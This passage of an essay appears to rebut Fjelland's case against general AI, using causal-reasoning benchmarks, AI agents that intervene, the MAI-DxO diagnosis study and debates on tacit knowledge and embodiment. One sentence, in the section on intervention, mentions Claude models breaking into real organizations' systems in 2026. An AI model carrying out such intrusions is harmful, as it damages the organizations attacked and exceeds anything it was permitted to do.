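On CLadder, the best reasoning models now score over 90 percent. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, published in October, that this shows much less than it seems to. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as the question's length and its first two probabilities. It got 87 percent right. In one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". In another,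 comparing the first two numbers is nearly always enough.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted the description of the causal diagram from the CLadder questions, and five leading models lost at most 4.2 points. Even without the numbers needed for the calculation, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. CLadder has been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think models have probably picked up its patterns in training.

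This is a serious objection to CLadder as a test, but their own results include an exception: questions about what would have happened otherwise when fixed rules determine the outcome, as in the firing squad. The random forest got 49 percent of these right, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 got 70 percent when answering directly and 94 percent when allowed to reason. It was not using the forest's shortcuts, and the gain from reasoning suggests that it was working something out, though it may still have learned subtler patterns from published CLadder questions.

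Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals with abstract names, and every commercial model scored between 48 and 53 percent. They asked for one-word answers, which may have kept the models from working through the questions, though switching reasoning on did not help. It would be odd for GPT-5.5 to do no better than GPT-3.5 on such questions, so somebody should repeat the test with an ordinary prompt before drawing conclusions from it.

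Questions about ordinary prose avoid some of these problems. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to draft three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages, and people then checked and edited the questions. The easiest question is about a cause given in the passage, the next is about what a new action would lead to, and the hardest is about what would have happened if the past had been different. Each question has five options, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time on average.

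| | Cause in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The models' scores fall by about 20 points from the easiest questions to the hardest, while people's fall by about five, so Pearl's ladder does describe where machines have trouble. Li and colleagues examined a smaller Gemini model's wrong answers to the counterfactual questions and found that about half were statements with no basis in the passage. These are not the latest models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

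But the mini-Turing test requires only the performance of a three-year-old, not that of an educated adult. The question about one sample passage is whether earlier detection of a blocked coronary artery would have limited the damage to the heart, which a three-year-old could not answer. On any ordinary reading of Pearl and Mackenzie's standard, language models now meet it, and Fjelland's claim that computers cannot answer causal questions is false.

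Language models are less good at long chains of consequences. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models 220 open questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" These questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, split each reply into causal steps, checked whether the reply supported them, and graded the whole against a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, and the others scored between 52 and 59. The most common fault in weak answers was a jump from a cause to a distant effect without the steps in between. Alternative history written by people often has the same fault, and the main results compare models only with each other, so they do not show that people do better.

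### Can computers intervene?

Fjelland might say that the machines rely on other people's interventions. But his premise was that computers cannot intervene, and some of his own examples count against it. AlphaGo learned partly from the results of its own moves, and DeepMind used the same approach on Atari games. Pearl told Mackenzie that such training puts a machine on rung "one and three-fourths". The machine learns what its own actions do, but without a causal model it cannot predict the effect of a move it has never tried, or of two actions combined.

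Agents built on language models can also intervene, because they can choose what to try. An agent looking for a bug changes one line of a program, reruns it and checks whether the error is gone. This is the same procedure as sealing a water pump to see whether the cholera stops. The Claude models that broke into real organizations' systems in 2026 were also intervening, regardless of what they believed about their surroundings.

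A system might learn to experiment by reading about experiments. The host of Causal Bandits Podcast put this argument, from Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind, to Pearl. Some of the training text describes experiments and their results, and Lampinen showed, at least in simple cases, that a model can learn strategies for finding causes from such passive data. A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly argues that people learn about causes by running trials, and that a language model picks up both the knowledge and the decision-making by imitation.

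Some methods that this literature calls interventional involve no actual intervention. Roy and Parbhoo propose an "interventional agent" in which a language model answers questions such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program uses the answers to raise or lower the probability of each causal diagram. If the model is right nine times out of ten, each answer shifts the odds between diagrams that disagree about it by a factor of nine. But because nobody sets any variable, the model can only guess or rely on background knowledge when the observations leave two diagrams equally possible, whereas a real experiment would settle the matter.

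Fjelland's best reply is that a computer program is part of the idealized world he describes, and that acting there is different from acting among things and people. The distinction is fair, but it changes his premise from "computers cannot intervene" to "computers cannot intervene in the right kind of world". He would then have to explain why the kind of world matters to the logic of cause and effect.

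### Smoking and lung cancer

Fjelland's own discussion of smoking raises a more basic doubt about whether one has to intervene at all. The researchers Fjelland describes only compared people with lung cancer and people without it.

The difficulty is that something else, such as a gene, might dispose people both to smoke and to get cancer. Pearl's theory shows what researchers need to get round this. Suppose z stands for all the common causes of smoking (x) and cancer (y). Then

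P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z).

In words, we compare smokers and non-smokers who are alike in z, then average over the values of z in the whole population. The left side is about an intervention, while everything on the right comes from observation. Equating the two sides assumes that z leaves out no common cause. Observations alone cannot prove that assumption, so researchers have to defend it with other knowledge.

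This is much closer to Pearl's diagnosis than to Fjelland's. The researchers needed a model but did not have to run an experiment that made people smoke. Global warming, which Fjelland mentions as one of the great causal questions of our time, is similar, since there is no second Earth without the emissions to compare ours with.

Fjelland could answer that the researchers got their idea of a cause from pushing and pulling things since infancy. That may be how people acquire the idea, but language models have acquired enough of it to answer the questions, apparently from the written record of what people did and what happened next.

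## Tacit knowledge in medicine, laboratories and robots

A written record of what people did is of limited use to a machine if experts cannot put their skill into words. Fjelland bases this worry on the Dreyfus brothers' five-stage model of skill, in which experts who try to explain what they do fall back to a lower stage. His everyday example is walking, which most of us do expertly, though our descriptions of it leave the skill out.

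Martin and Williams use chess to explain why rules are not enough. Beginners learn not to give up a queen for a pawn. Unlike the rules for moving the pieces, this advice holds only when other things are equal, and a strong player knows when to ignore it.

They present Dreyfus's case against chess programs as a process of elimination. A program could check every possible game, but Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computer chess, estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ of them. It could use a mathematical shortcut, as a 1951 machine did for nim, a game in which two players take turns removing matches from one of several rows and whoever takes the last match wins. The shortcut is to write the row sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in each column. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), a player should take two matches from the first row, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. Nobody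 knows of such a shortcut for chess. The remaining option he considered was to follow experts' rules of thumb, but these omit the experts' skill. Dreyfus overlooked the method Deep Blue used, which drew on records of what experts had done.

### From Watson to MAI-DxO

Medicine has many such records, but Fjelland's medical example is IBM's failure with Watson. Watson beat the two best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, using 200 million stored pages of information. IBM then promised to turn it into a super-doctor with access to all the medical literature. By 2019, IBM had closed some of the projects, others had failed badly, and the remaining ones were assistants for routine tasks. Fjelland thinks IBM overestimated its machine and underestimated what doctors do.

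That may be true of Watson, but another company has since come much closer to what IBM promised. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The second comparison is more informative, because generalists cannot be expected to recognize every rare disease.

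The physicians in this study could look things up. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier version in which 21 doctors worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They got 19.9 percent of the hard cases right, against 85 percent for MAI-DxO. The gap is still large in the later, fairer comparison.

MAI-DxO is a single language model playing five roles, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. One role keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two track the cost and check the work. One patient in the study had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a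 vague explanation. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it.

The Dreyfus brothers thought that spelling out a procedure makes an expert perform worse. Here an explicit division of labour apparently helped, though we can't tell from one case how often it does.

The study's main limitation is that someone had already put the cases into words. Someone had noticed the patient's bruises, thought them worth recording and found out about the fruit. MAI-DxO had to choose what to ask, which is part of a doctor's skill and close to the sense of relevance that Dreyfus thought machines lacked. But it did not have to notice that a patient looked frightened or was leaving something out. The *Journal* also publishes its cases, so some may have been in the model's training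 data.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study of real patients talking to the system. Matching specialists on real, messy cases would count most against Fjelland, and the system has not yet been shown to do this. The result does show that Watson's failure was a poor guide to what machines could do in medicine.

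Fjelland's later worry that people will lose skills they stop practising has some support. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. After a few months, they found fewer growths without AI than they had before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline.

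### Can a laboratory's knowledge be written down?

Polanyi thought that beginners in a laboratory need a skilled teacher. To test whether a language model can take that teacher's place, we would have to give beginners a real task at the bench, some with a textbook, some with a model and some with an experienced colleague, and compare how often their experiments worked. Asking them questions about experiments would be a weaker test, because people can know a procedure and still botch it.

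The sociologist Harry Collins has spent 45 years among the physicists who detect gravitational waves. He is not a physicist but has twice passed as one in a version of the Turing test that used people instead of machines. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) concludes that "language contains practice". Someone who talks with a group for long enough can acquire an understanding that its members cannot tell from their own, without doing what they do.

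This is a problem for Fjelland's argument. If talk can replace practice to that extent, a machine that learns from language may not need hands to understand an experiment. Collins thinks the difficulty for such a machine is instead that much of the talk never reaches the internet.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, develop this argument with an earlier survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that radically criticized their detectors. The paper looked professional, and one physicist praised its equations and figures, but all of them decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations were incestuous, and it read like a typical attack on relativity, a cause they considered long dead. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists form such judgements mostly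 by talking in small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently join.

The survey supports this only in part. An author's record, a journal's standing and a pattern of citations are all written down. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, but a neural network does not need a stated threshold, just as it does not need a list of criteria for cats. Their argument is stronger for very new research, where the experts have not yet written anything down. Even there the obstacle is access, which a laboratory could partly provide by recording its meetings.

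Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tried a more direct test. They told several models that LIGO, an American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting each other, and asked for a write-up for a physics journal. Such a detection is impossible because a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses and because the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO. Only one or two of the models identified the first problem, and none identified the second.

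The second error is easy to check. For a small body circling a non-rotating black hole, the gravitational waves at the last stable orbit have a frequency of roughly 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses. Here that gives about 4 hertz, and LIGO can detect very little below 10 hertz.

A good physicist would have objected, so the models did badly. But the mass limit and the frequency formula are both in textbooks, so the missing knowledge was not tacit. The models failed to apply it to a request that took the discovery for granted. Collins and colleagues also asked whether such detectors could pick up an unusual, symmetrical kind of wave. Some answers ignored that nobody can turn a detector several kilometres long to face the source. That is closer to what Collins means by tacit knowledge, since people who work with the instrument would hardly think to mention it. Collins and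 colleagues call their work a demonstration and admit that such prompts would rarely come up.

The models did better on ordinary questions. Two physicists gave ChatGPT between 6 and 10 out of 10 for its answers about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Its marks fell to almost nothing when Collins and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. A physicist could follow the same instruction as an exercise but would still know the papers were wrong.

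Collins and Thorne doubt that a language model's later success on a problem it once failed would show better reasoning. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle, and about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne say that people had written about the variant in the meantime, or that engineers had fixed the answer by hand. Either explanation could be true of one famous puzzle, but as general accounts of progress both are hard to reconcile with the new mathematical proofs, which nobody had written about beforehand.

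They do not claim that the limits are permanent. Collins even suggests that language models might one day acquire something like a child's early upbringing, if they learn to recognize speech and objects well enough. Fjelland claims that general AI is impossible in principle, and limits that may be temporary are not enough to support that.

### Tacit knowledge inside a network

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can already have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. It lies between having a rule written down somewhere inside and merely behaving as if one followed it. Davies sets three conditions:

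- The system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- Where several inputs call on the same piece of knowledge, a single mechanism inside the system must produce all the answers.
- Those inputs must share a property that sends them to this mechanism.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to a dozen questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have tacit knowledge of the fact if all the answers depend on one internal component, but it has none if it memorized each answer separately.

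Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", with no element common to both. Budding replies that language models place words with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space, and that this closeness can substitute for a shared element.

The evidence comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it gave wrong answers, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the right answer back. They then edited the stored fact so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one memorized sentence would not have had this effect. Budding calls the evidence preliminary because it does not confirm that the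 network uses exactly the same pathway for all such questions.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a language model only looks up sentences, but it has little to do with Polanyi's cyclist, because anyone who knows where the Eiffel Tower is can say so. Davies calls knowledge tacit when the system does not store it as a readable statement, whereas Polanyi meant knowledge that its holder cannot fully express. Budding also leaves open whether Davies's kind is knowledge in any stronger sense. Fjelland had already conceded, after AlphaGo, that networks can handle tacit knowledge. He would have to deny that this extends to the everyday world, and the location of a tower is an everyday fact.

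### Bodies and robots

Fjelland's case looks stronger for manual skills. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the example of Cook Ding, who carves an ox perfectly in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. Cheng concludes that nobody could write such a skill down, even in principle, because rules are discrete and the skill consists of continuous quantities that all depend on one another.

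That goes too far, because physicists routinely write equations for continuous quantities that depend on one another. Polanyi's formula for the bicycle is a simple example. Cheng is arguing against Collins, who thinks that we could in principle explain cycling completely, but that riders cannot calculate fast enough to use the explanation. A machine can calculate fast enough. As Chuma and colleagues summarize it, Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: knowledge that people merely happen not to have stated, bodily skill, which machines can reproduce, and knowledge held by a community. Collins regards only the third as a lasting obstacle, whereas Fjelland puts more weight on the body.

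Cheng also says that robots programmed with rules kept failing, and the real advances came when robots learned by trial and error or by imitating people. This fits the history of language models, but Cheng reports no test of a robot. A demanding test would put a general-purpose robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and give it jobs it has not practised.

If a robot earned a perfect score in that kitchen, Fjelland could take its success as support for the importance of bodies, since a robot has a body and can intervene in the world. The success would count against his further demand that a machine grow up and belong to a culture, unless imitating people amounts to an upbringing. If the robot failed, we would learn that its particular body was not enough, but little about whether intelligence requires a body.

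In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence requires a consistent link between symbols and the external things they stand for (grounding), but not a presence in physical space (embodiment). They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting what will happen, understanding causes and learning from experience. They say language models show that prediction does not require even grounding. In their view, the other three require an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does, but this can be digital. They imagine a language model that earns money online by selling software, tries several methods and expands the one that pays best. A person helps with identity checks but contributes no ideas.

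The example is believable, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definition, which excludes handling objects and moving around. Ma and Narayanan first respond to this objection by saying that intelligence does not require physical intuition. This doesn't answer Fjelland, because he is writing about human-like general intelligence, which includes knowing how to carry a full cup.

They also respond that a machine could learn physical intuition from pictures and sound, citing systems that have picked up ideas such as gravity from images alone. But they concede that this is very inefficient and that a body "may be the only tractable way" to do it, and they expect AI to become intelligent first with a body. So they disagree with Fjelland about what is possible in principle but are fairly close to him about what is practical.

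They also answer an older complaint by Dreyfus that discrete symbols cannot capture a continuous world. A signal with no frequencies above B can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken more than 2B times a second. People hear nothing above about 20,000 hertz, so a little over 40,000 samples a second will capture everything they can hear. Digital form is therefore not the problem. But owning a perfect recording of a violinist does not make someone able to play the violin, and the dispute about skill is over what it takes to get from the recording to that ability.

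### The psychiatrist's patients

Fjelland's most memorable example, about understanding people, comes from the writer Theodore Roszak, who asks us to imagine a skilled and hard-working psychiatrist with a full waiting room. Some of the patients are suicidal, some hallucinate, and some are terrified that people who mean to hurt them are watching them. The psychiatrist does everything possible, yet they all get worse. Roszak then tells us that the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and the patients are prisoners there.

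Fjelland uses this against Harari's idea that computers could understand people by deciphering their biochemistry. It works well there, since no brain scan would reveal the camp. But language models learn from descriptions of situations, not from brain chemistry. The reader of Roszak's story also learns the decisive fact from a single word of text, and a language model can be given the same word.

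The scurvy case has a similar structure on a smaller scale. The patient's weak legs suggested a nerve disorder until MAI-DxO connected them with an operation and a diet. It reinterpreted the symptoms in light of the patient's circumstances, as Fjelland says we must do with the prisoners.

Fjelland's defenders can reply that the word "Buchenwald" means something to readers only because they already share a human world. Readers have been afraid, hungry and at someone's mercy, if only a little, and they draw on that experience to understand the word. On this view, a machine that has never been afraid has nothing to draw on, even if it connects the right sentences.

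This may well be true of what it is like to understand the prisoners, but it is weaker as a claim about behaviour. Fjelland himself says that few of us can put ourselves in the shoes of a concentration-camp prisoner and that we understand such people only to some degree. Most of us know about the camps from the books of survivors and historians, and a language model learns from the same books.
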